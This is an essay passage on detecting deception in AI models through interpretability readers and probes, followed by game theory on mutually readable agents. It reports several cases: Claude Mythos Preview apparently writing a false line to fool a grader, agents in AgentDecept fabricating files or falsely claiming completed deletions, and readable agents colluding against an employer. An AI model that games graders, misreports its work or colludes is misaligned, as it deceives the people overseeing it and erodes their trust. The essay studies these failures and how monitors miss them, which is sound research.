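Two cases from Anthropic's audits show how much interpretation a reading can need. The first is the false line "No_macro_used=True" in Claude Mythos Preview's script, which the verbalizer's text described as a trick on the grader. If the text is right, the line was a lie, because the model knew it had used a macro and wanted the grader to think otherwise.

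Anyone can check that the line is false, but the motive is harder to confirm. The line is at the top of the script, so the model could have written it intending to obey, then used a macro further down and never gone back to correct it. The verbalizer's text counts against this explanation, but verbalizers confabulate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later studied a similar kind of awareness in Opus 4.6, in the experiment on rewards for even numbers. That experiment supports the idea that such models can represent what a grader rewards, but it doesn't show what Mythos Preview meant by this line.

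In the same audit, Anthropic's tools also found features related to concealment and to avoiding suspicion while the model was breaking rules, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model. Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved" but did not say that deceptive behaviour had gone.

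In the second case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple sum and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions were to report results accurately, and they described the tool's output as hidden from the user for security reasons. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different result.

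The answer, 491, was true, but a user who had asked the model to use the tool would naturally assume that the answer came from it. If the model intended the user to assume that, this could be a case of misleading or concealing. The verbalizer's text mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

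They checked part of this with an attribution graph, the method that traced the question about Dallas. The graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When the model answered, it drew on both its own result and the tool's 492, but its own had more influence. This explains where the number came from without assuming any wish to deceive.

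The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. A long deception needs preparation, but a model could form the intention to leave out one awkward fact as it answers. The interpretability tool also sometimes misses what a model is thinking, so it may have missed earlier signs. A better test would be to suppress the state in which the model registers the discrepancy and see what it says. If it still answered 491 without comment, the discrepancy probably played no part in the omission. If it started or stopped saying that the answer came from the tool, that change would need explaining.

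A search of the verbalizer's text for references to deception would have flagged both cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpreted the two cases differently because of where the references appeared and what else the model was computing.

### Probes for deception

Most attempts to detect deception automatically use linear probes. In one of the most influential, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with simple examples of honest and dishonest answers. They then tested the probes on more realistic situations, such as one where the model plays a trading bot and hides insider trading from its boss. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat triggered a false alarm, their probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers. They still thought the probe wasn't good enough to be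 a robust defence.

The results are much worse when the lies in the test differ more from those in the training data. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on a mixture of lies and tested them on four other kinds. They measured performance by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion weights:

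| What the model does | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on this kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| denies knowing the user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a dangerous context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

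A score of 0.13 is far worse than guessing. It means the probe scored the honest answer higher 87% of the time. Using an earlier layer raised the third result from 0.31 to 0.64 but barely changed the fourth.

The right-hand column suggests that the activations contain information that separates lies from honest answers. But those probes were trained on labelled examples of the kind of lie they were looking for, and they read the model's state after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect has no such examples. At the default threshold, the probe trained on other lies caught 99% of the first kind of lie in the table and none of the last. Moustafa and colleagues left false-alarm rates for later work, so the table doesn't show how well the probes would work in practice.

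*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) supports the same conclusion. After comparing 2,000 probes, it rejects the idea of a universal detector and recommends matching each probe to a type of deception. On one test set, this raised a similar score from 0.37 to 0.70, a large improvement that still leaves many errors.

Some failures are easier to fix. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes on Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile when the style of the text changed. After training on a wider range of styles, they scored about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen before. Better training data can stop a probe from mistaking style for dishonesty, but it may not help the probe detect kinds of lies that are missing from the data.

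A more serious problem is that probes seem best at detecting lies that researchers asked for. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly, but barely distinguished uninstructed deception from them. Uninstructed deception is closer to what an auditor would be looking for, though it made up only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers from an 8-billion-weight model and 122 of the 2,928 from a 70-billion-weight one.

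In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected examples of agents deceiving without being instructed to. They gave nine models up to 477 tasks each in simulated versions of everyday apps. Every task put some pressure on the agent, such as a broken file or a notice from someone in authority. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another, which got a higher score for completing the task, wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label.

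An AI judge compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Among the runs where it reached a verdict, the judge found deception in none of Claude Opus 5's and about a quarter of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. It didn't try to establish intent. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. It may have been lying or have lost track of what it had done.

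Zhang and colleagues then tested a probe for explicit false claims on runs by Gemini models. The falsehood probe had an AUROC of 0.98, but how many deceptive runs it caught depended heavily on how many false alarms they allowed:

| False alarms per harmless turn | Runs with a false claim that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 |

Runs averaged 16 turns, so the probe had many chances to raise a false alarm on an honest agent. A combined detector, which also looked for concealment and evasive wording, caught 18%, 36% and 74% of 39 deceptive runs at the same three settings. This sample had only two more deceptive runs than the sample in the table, so it provides very little evidence about whether probes can detect an omission.

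Zhang and colleagues also ran the probe on a different model from the ones that had misreported their work. They fed the finished transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and read its activations. A second model can detect that a report doesn't match the record, and a monitor that does this well is useful. But the second model's activations can't reveal whether Gemini knew that its report was false.

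### Finding a real lie

To test a detector of deliberate deception, researchers need examples they know are deliberate. Smith and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, think the lack of such examples is the main bottleneck in the field. It is hard to tell whether a model is deceiving strategically or by reflex, as with the loan model, and models also readily act out stories.

In one published test, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. There has, but Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it in a reply that described its own posture and the adrenaline in its veins. The reply looks more like fiction than an attempt to deceive. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher would. An actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience,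 and a probe trained on replies like Gemini's might learn to detect acting instead of deception.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to change its answer without convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, or prompts close to a jailbreak. With stories like the one about the secret agent, telling the model it could stop playing a role was almost always enough to change its answer. If the prompt had changed Gemini's view of what it was, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues modelled this setup on the first kind of lie in Moustafa and colleagues' table. So the probes trained on other lies did best on the kind where it may be least clear that the model is lying.

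The obvious remedies are only partial. Researchers could use cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, but a detector that does well on those may be detecting the written statement rather than the deception. They could instead look for any statement that the model believes is false, whatever its motive. That would be easier to study but would miss misleading truths and omissions, and researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. If an agent quietly blocks a payment to a supplier while telling the manager that the invoice is genuine, the blocked payment reveals the deception.

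Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found useful examples in models that companies had already released, so nobody had to invent a story or train in a secret for the experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent certain political subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers about these subjects but sometimes gave true ones, so they evidently had the knowledge. The models may not intend to deceive anyone, since censorship could also work as a reflex.

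Casademunt and colleagues trained their probes on pairs of conversations in which the model makes the same true statement, for example about blue whales, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. These probes also worked on the censored subjects, which suggests that they had picked up something more general than the topic. A much simpler method, in which the researchers showed the model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, did at least about as well. The verdicts were nearly as good as those of an uncensored model. Asking the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller model called its answer inaccurate more often when it was true than when it was false.

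Asking today's models is a useful check because it requires no access to their activations. It is less reassuring when a model wants to hide something and recognises its own work.

### When deception is rare

If deception is rare, even an excellent detector will raise mostly false alarms, as with Google's probes for cyberattacks. Suppose it catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, which is about as good as the best result from 2025. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, then among a million answers the detector correctly flags 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flags 9,999 of the honest ones, so

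share of alarms that are right = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The same detector's alarms are right much more often where deception is common. Half are right if one answer in 100 is deceptive, and 97% are right if one in four is, as in Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs under pressure. Researchers usually test detectors on sets with plenty of lies, so an employer could see few false alarms in the published results but find that almost all the alarms in the office, where deception is rarer, are false.

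An alarm that is right 1% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the estimated chance of deception from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. If checking an invoice takes a minute, the employer would spend less than two hours on false alarms for each forgery found, which may be worthwhile. But such an alarm would be a poor reason to shut the agent down or accuse its developer. If a second detector with the same error rates flagged the same invoice, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the estimated chance would rise to about one in two. However, two probes trained on similar data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

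An alarm is harder to check when it is about a motive. Someone can call a supplier to find out whether an invoice was forged, but there is no comparable outside source to confirm whether an agent deliberately left a line out of its summary.

### Sincere self-deception

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested why a readable deceiver might stop knowing the truth. In his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he argued that if animals gain by deceiving one another, they also gain by spotting deception. A liar who knows the truth may give it away through small signs, such as nervousness, that someone who sincerely believes the falsehood wouldn't show. So natural selection should favour a certain amount of self-deception, which hides some facts and motives from the deceiver's own conscious mind.

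An experiment in humans supports this. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele had people do a difficult mental task, then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. That half was more overconfident than the rest when privately estimating their own performance. Both halves could overrate themselves because it feels good, so that motive can't explain the difference. The researchers also gave people partly random feedback, and those whose confidence it happened to raise were more persuasive in person.

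Something similar happens to debaters, who are often assigned sides at random in competitions. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found that debaters came to think better of the side they had to argue for.

These experiments show that people's beliefs shift when they have something to gain from persuading others, and that confident people are more persuasive. They don't show that self-deception evolved to help people persuade others. One reason to doubt that it did is that people are bad at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined many experiments and found that people were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If liars are so hard to catch, it isn't obvious why anyone would need to believe their own lies. But most of the lie-detection experiments involved strangers with little at stake, and Trivers's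 argument is mainly about people who know each other well.

The argument needs a process that keeps the deceivers who go unnoticed, but that process doesn't have to be genetic. Training also keeps some behaviours and discards others, and training a system against a reader can teach it to satisfy the reader instead of becoming honest. This doesn't mean the system would come to deceive itself. Self-deception is only one way a reader's results could end up wrong, and none of the studies here shows it in a model.

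The comparison with people also has limits. Human self-deception only has to fool observers who see a face and hear a voice. A person could keep the truth somewhere in the brain and still look sincere, but a reader with access to every activation might find it. To be safe from that reader, a system would have to lack the truth altogether, and then it couldn't use the truth either. If the payments agent really couldn't tell forged invoices from genuine ones, it would pay them all, and its employer would soon notice.

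Some false beliefs would interfere much less with the agent's work. It could recognise the forgery but sincerely believe that the manager doesn't want to hear about problems of this size. That belief wouldn't make the agent any worse at paying invoices, and would help it finish by five. A reader would report that the agent was honest and had left out something it thought unimportant. To discover more, the reader would have to trace where the belief came from, and find that the agent adopts it when a deadline is near and drops it when there is plenty of time. Alternatively, the employer could ask the manager whether they want to hear about such problems.

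## Trust and bargaining between readable minds

If the payments agent's employer can buy a reader, so can the suppliers, and their agents could then read the payments agent while it reads them. Immanuel Kant considered an extreme version of this in his *Anthropology* (1798). He wrote that another planet might have rational beings who can only think aloud, awake or asleep, in company or alone. Kant couldn't see how such beings would live in peace unless they were all "as pure as angels".

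*Kant on Anthropology and Alienology* (Cohen, 2008) explains Kant's doubt about aliens who can't hide their thoughts. If their thoughts were like ours, they would insult and embarrass each other all day, though Cohen allows that their manners might adapt so that calling someone fat would no longer be rude. Humans avoid this by keeping quiet and being polite, which Kant didn't count as deceit because everyone knows not to take compliments literally. Jean-Jacques Rousseau might have expected the inability to deceive to make the aliens better, because he traced human wickedness to the gap between what people are and what they seem. On Cohen's reading, the ability to hide our thoughts is a symptom of human malice and also part of the remedy for it.

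Kant's aliens reveal all their thoughts. The philosopher David Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank argued that an honest agent can profit from a narrower kind of openness, in which others can see whether someone is the type to cheat.

### How readable an honest agent has to be

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. A supplier can send good parts or faulty ones, and the payments agent can pay in full or stop the payment. Each has to choose before knowing what the other has done. Call the honest choice cooperating and the other one defecting, and let the payoffs be:

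| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both act on this, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Gauthier's answer, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), is to choose what kind of agent to be before choosing what to do. He recommends being a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with others of the same kind and defects against everyone else. This makes sense only if people can tell the kinds apart. Gauthier considers people at least "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they intend, so cheats miss many chances to cooperate. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush may embarrass a liar by revealing the lie, but being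 known to blush is a great advantage when people need to trust you.

A short calculation shows how well the agents need to read each other. Suppose each reads the other's type correctly with probability p, independently of what the other reads. A conditional cooperator cooperates if it reads the other as a conditional cooperator, and otherwise defects. When two of them meet, there are four possibilities:

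- both read correctly and cooperate (probability p², payoff 3)
- only you read correctly, so you cooperate and the other defects (p(1 − p), payoff 0)
- only the other reads correctly, so you defect and the other cooperates (p(1 − p), payoff 5)
- both misread and defect ((1 − p)², payoff 1)

Your average payoff is therefore

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

A defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 5 if the cooperator misreads it and 1 otherwise, which averages

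5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p

If everyone else is a conditional cooperator, being one does better than defecting when 1 + 3p − p² is greater than 5 − 4p. This simplifies to p² − 7p + 4 < 0, which holds when p is above (7 − √33)/2, or about 0.63.

Cooperators need better readings when they are rare. A conditional cooperator who meets a defector gets 1 if it reads correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so p on average, while two defectors always get 1 each. If only a fifth of the population are conditional cooperators, being one pays better when

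0.2(1 + 3p − p²) + 0.8p > 0.2(5 − 4p) + 0.8

This simplifies to p² − 11p + 8 < 0, so p must be above (11 − √89)/2, or about 0.78. The table gives average payoffs at several levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy (p) | Cooperator, all others cooperators | Defector, all others cooperators | Cooperator, a fifth cooperators | Defector, a fifth cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.00 | 0.85 | 1.40 |
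| 70% | 2.61 | 2.20 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| 80% | 2.76 | 1.80 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

If only one agent in a hundred is a conditional cooperator, the threshold is about 98%.

People's 54% accuracy in lie-detection experiments would be too low even in a population of only cooperators. Judging the character of someone you know is probably easier. A probe that sorted agents correctly 95% of the time would easily exceed the first two thresholds, but it would have to stay that accurate when defectors tried to look like cooperators.

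Conditional cooperators gain partly by cheating other cooperators by mistake. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added these gains to Gauthier's argument but still found it defective, because it arguably works only for one rational agent who joins a population that follows fixed rules. The calculation above has the same limitation, since it holds everyone else's type fixed while you choose yours. If the others are choosing too, each person's best choice depends on what they expect the rest to do. At 70% accuracy, a conditional cooperator does better only if more than about 42% of the others are also conditional cooperators. People therefore have a reason to become more honest if the population starts above that share and less honest if it starts below, even though they read each other equally well in both cases.

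When one of Gauthier's agents sees that the other is about to cooperate, it would still gain 2 by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* asks why anyone should expect an agent to carry out a visible intention when it would benefit from ignoring it. Peter Danielson avoids the question by treating this as a design problem. If a programmer writes a conditional cooperator, the rule is part of the program, so nobody reconsiders it once play begins.

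### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what this makes possible in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, each program can read the other's text, and the programs then choose. Suppose both players submit this one:

1. If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate and both players get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is an equilibrium, and cooperation is stable in a game played only once.

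The same trick supports unfair outcomes too. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to, which is 1 in this game. For example, one player's program could always cooperate while the other's cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player would get 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, and the second 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The first player has no reason to leave this deal, because they would get only 1 by leaving. So agents that can read each other perfectly can keep a bargain, but they still have to agree on which one to make.

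Checking for identical text is also fragile. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, points out that two such programs would defect against each other if one had an extra space or stated the same rule in reverse order ("if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate"). Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' text for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

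It would be better to look at what the other program does. The obvious way is to run it against yours and copy its move. But if both players do this, each program keeps running the other and neither ever makes a move.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs this with a small amount of chance:

1. With a small probability, such as 5%, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy what it does.

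When two of these programs meet, each simulated copy has a 5% chance of stopping the chain. The chain averages 20 copies and exceeds 100 less than 1% of the time. The last copy cooperates, the program that simulated it does the same, and so on back to the two real programs, which both cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, so cooperating is still much better. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

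Other researchers have replaced simulation with proof. Their program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though, as with simulation, each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the claim that the two programs cooperate. If there were a proof of P, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. So we can prove that *if P is provable, then P is true*. Löb's theorem states that whenever this is provable, P itself is provable, so the programs find a proof and cooperate.

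The theorem also works for any other action, so programs that searched for proofs of each other's defection, and defected when they found one, would defect. Oesterheld agrees with Filan that it matters to look for the good outcome first.

Two people who write their programs separately might choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that the simulating program and the proof-seeking program also cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be impossible to prove anything about what an opponent will do if it is a large neural network. They add that Oesterheld's repaired programs support far fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's do.

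Oesterheld's program only runs a copy of its opponent, so it isn't reading a mind. A copy is enough in a game with one move and two options. But during an agreement that has to last for years, situations will arise that nobody has thought to simulate, and an agent that understands its partner's goals would have a better idea of what to expect.

### Secrets and promises

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments go to war. War is expensive, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists among Fearon's explanations that each side has private information it has an incentive to misrepresent, such as its military strength, and that the sides can't make believable commitments to peace. Mutual reading helps much more with the problem of private information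 than with the problem of commitment.

Two countries, A and B, both claim a territory worth 100. A offers B a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. War reduces each side's payoff by 20. B has a 30% chance of winning if its army is weak and a 70% chance if it's strong, so a weak B expects 30 − 20 = 10 from fighting and a strong B expects 70 − 20 = 50. A doesn't know whether B's army is strong, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is.

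If A offers 50, B accepts whatever its strength, and A keeps 50. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, while a strong B fights and A expects 30 − 20 = 10. The low offer is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 to A on average, so A makes it. If B is strong, the result is a war that neither side wanted. A strong B can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak B would announce the same thing. If A could read B's strength, it would offer a strong B 50 and keep 50, rather than fight a war from which it expects 10.

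Now suppose A knows that B is weak this year and will be strong next year. If A fights now, it expects 70 − 20 = 50. If it waits, B can demand 90 next year, because A would then expect only 10 from a war. B promises never to ask for more than 40, and a perfect reader confirms that B means it. Waiting is worth 60 to A if B keeps its word and 10 if it doesn't, so A should wait only if it is more than 80% sure that the promise will hold. The reading is good evidence of what B intends today, but next year B could get 90 by changing its mind.

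A reader could partly make up for this by looking for a disposition to keep promises even when keeping them becomes disadvantageous, which Gauthier recommends. That disposition is better evidence of how a mind will act next year than a sincere intention to keep its current promise. A language model's fixed weights may make its dispositions unusually durable, but its owner can retrain or replace it overnight. A supplier who has read the payments agent and found it honest would still need reason to think the employer won't change it before the bill is due.

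Ford applies radical interpretability to treaties and arms races. The appeal is that inspectors can count a country's missiles but can't see its plans to build more after they leave. If both governments did their planning with minds that the other could read, a government with no such plans could prove it, and its rival would have less reason to build missiles out of fear. Governments are already partly readable because they publish their laws and deliberate in public. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a policy such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists is a bit like source code. But reading would do little about a race that both sides want to win, and it could start another race to build better readers and better ways to hide, such as encryption.

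### Power over the mind being read

Kant also worried about openness that goes only one way. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes a man who would like to tell someone what he really thinks about his associates, the government and religion. The man doesn't dare, because the listener might hide his own opinions and use the man's against him. If the man admits his faults while the listener hides his own, the man also loses some of the listener's respect.

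The payments agent would have the same problem if it haggled over a price. Suppose it will pay up to 100 for a part that costs the supplier 60 to make. If neither can read the other, they may settle near 80, but a supplier that can read the agent's limit will ask for 99.

The agent could protect itself with a rule that it never pays more than 65, as long as it couldn't drop the rule and the supplier could see that it couldn't. The supplier would do best to accept 65, so being readable would now work in the agent's favour. This is why a player can gain by moving first and in full view, as an auctioneer does by publishing the rules of the auction. But if the supplier has an equally firm rule never to sell below 95, there will be no sale, even though any price between 60 and 100 would leave both better off. So one-sided reading is most dangerous for an agent that can't commit itself to anything.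 (An agent that cooperates with everybody is worse off still, since Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of Danielson's programs recognise such agents and exploit them.)

Reading a mind can also reveal more than the question required. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's extension of the war example, country B has a weak point in one of two places, and A doesn't know which. Suppose A would gain 10 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 15 from one on the wrong place. With even odds, A expects to lose 2.5, so it doesn't attack. But inspectors who came to assess B's army would also see where the weak point was. If B would lose 30 in the attack, a strong B that let the inspectors in would keep only 20 of the 50 it got from the settlement, which is less than it would get by fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that war can therefore break out even though B could have proved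 its strength.

Reading a mind doesn't improve its goals. A country that reads its neighbour and finds a plan to destroy it has learned something useful, but it is no closer to peace and may now attack first. Mutual reading can also help agents cooperate against someone else. The equilibria that Tennenholtz found are good for the players, but people outside the game have no say in them. If a forger's agent and the payments agent could each verify that the other would never report a forgery, they could share the proceeds with little fear of betrayal, and the employer would lose.

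### Opening up to those who do the same

Letting agents choose what to reveal only partly answers these objections, because refusing to reveal something can be revealing. Suppose ten agents have different honesty scores, from 1 to 10, and each can prove its score. The agent with 10 proves it. Everyone then knows that the silent agents have 9 or less, so the agent with 9 has a reason to prove its score too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down the scale until only the agent with 1 has nothing to gain by speaking.

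Unravelling can fail when proof is expensive, when some agents can't supply it, or when disclosure also reveals something else, as it did with the weak point. But the option to disclose can hurt even agents who never use it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which an agent would rather withhold information from a principal, such as an employer, because a fully informed principal would offer terms the agent was only just willing to accept. In some equilibria, the agent ends up worse off than if it could prove nothing.

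DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device, such as a program, that examines the other players' devices and then decides both what to reveal and how to act. For example, B's device could be set to admit inspectors to the country only if A's device will then offer B at least 50 and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, B reveals nothing and fights. They proved that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it, including outcomes that waste nothing on war. Players who can only make commitments, or only disclose unconditionally, cannot always achieve this.

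A program that reveals its private information only if the other program does leads back to the endless regress of programs simulating each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapted Oesterheld's solution, so their programs reveal everything unconditionally with a small probability. With several players, each program has to simulate several others, and the number of simulated copies can grow too fast for random stopping to end the process. The programs therefore share a random number at each level of simulation so that they all stop together. A player can gain a little by exploiting the unconditional disclosures, but if these happen 1% of the time and the best possible payoff is 100, cheating can gain at most about 2.

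DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that this is far from practical. A player has to show that the code it has shared is the code that will make the decision, and sharing the code may give away the secrets it is supposed to protect. One of their suggestions is to put copies of the agents in a sealed box, where they can read each other in full but can report only what their devices have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), however, it may be impractical to make agents reveal their source code or commitment strategies. A neural network's commitments may also be implicit in its weights, and agents from different developers may be unable to interpret each other's weights without some prior coordination.

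Selective disclosure also gives the sender a chance to cheat. Suppose a reader finds a hidden plan 60% of the time, and the developer of an agent with such a plan privately runs the audit five times. If the results are independent, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one audit will come back clean, and the developer can publish only that one. A buyer who suspects this will trust a clean report less, even from an honest developer who ran the audit once. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who announces one test publicly and can then run more in secret. This sender does worse than one who could run only the announced test, provided that the audience is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender could run and the sender could gain by choosing among the results. An honest developer therefore has a reason to let an outsider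 count the audits.

### Trust after checking

If the supplier reads the payments agent before every delivery, it's not obvious that the supplier trusts the agent. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that trust matters because we have to act without guarantees, and that someone who has a proof doesn't need it, just as nobody has to trust that 5 × 11 is 55. On this view, agents that could read each other perfectly would get the benefits of trust without having to trust each other.

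In practice the supplier would still have to trust something, but it would be the reader, or whoever tested the reader, instead of the payments agent. O'Neill points out that making a chain of guarantees longer doesn't improve it unless it ends with someone we trust. The change may still be an improvement, because a few auditors can closely examine one reader on behalf of thousands of suppliers who can't each get to know the agent.

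C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives a different account, in which trusting something means relying on it without stopping to question it, as a climber relies on a rope. A climber who inspects the rope in the morning can trust it in this sense all afternoon. Likewise, the supplier could read the payments agent once, find that it is firmly disposed to pay its debts, and then stop reading it. A supplier that never stopped reading the agent would rely on it without trusting it.

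Nguyen also argues, in *Transparency Is Surveillance*, that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may start to act only for reasons outsiders can understand. Something similar could happen to minds under constant inspection. An agent that knew suppliers would read its thoughts might avoid any thought that looked bad out of context, including the thought that an invoice could be forged.

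For human beings, this is part of the case for mental privacy. In *Concealment and Exposure* (1998), the philosopher Thomas Nagel defends reticence on grounds close to Kant's. Everyone has hostile and foolish thoughts and knows that others do too. People can still work together because they don't have to acknowledge and respond to them. Nagel's argument applies even to people who have done nothing wrong, so saying they have "nothing to hide" doesn't answer it.

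In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and the data that devices record from people's brains, but it isn't legally binding. Nobody has shown that the payments agent has its own interest in privacy. But its activations contain suppliers' bank details and whatever the staff have told it, so reading them may intrude on the suppliers or staff.

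Because of unravelling, a right to refuse isn't enough to protect mental privacy. If an employer invites its human clerks to clear themselves of forgery with a brain scan, the most obviously innocent will volunteer first. Each scan makes the remaining clerks look a little more suspicious, until even those who object on principle may agree to one. To protect them, the law would have to stop the employer from asking.
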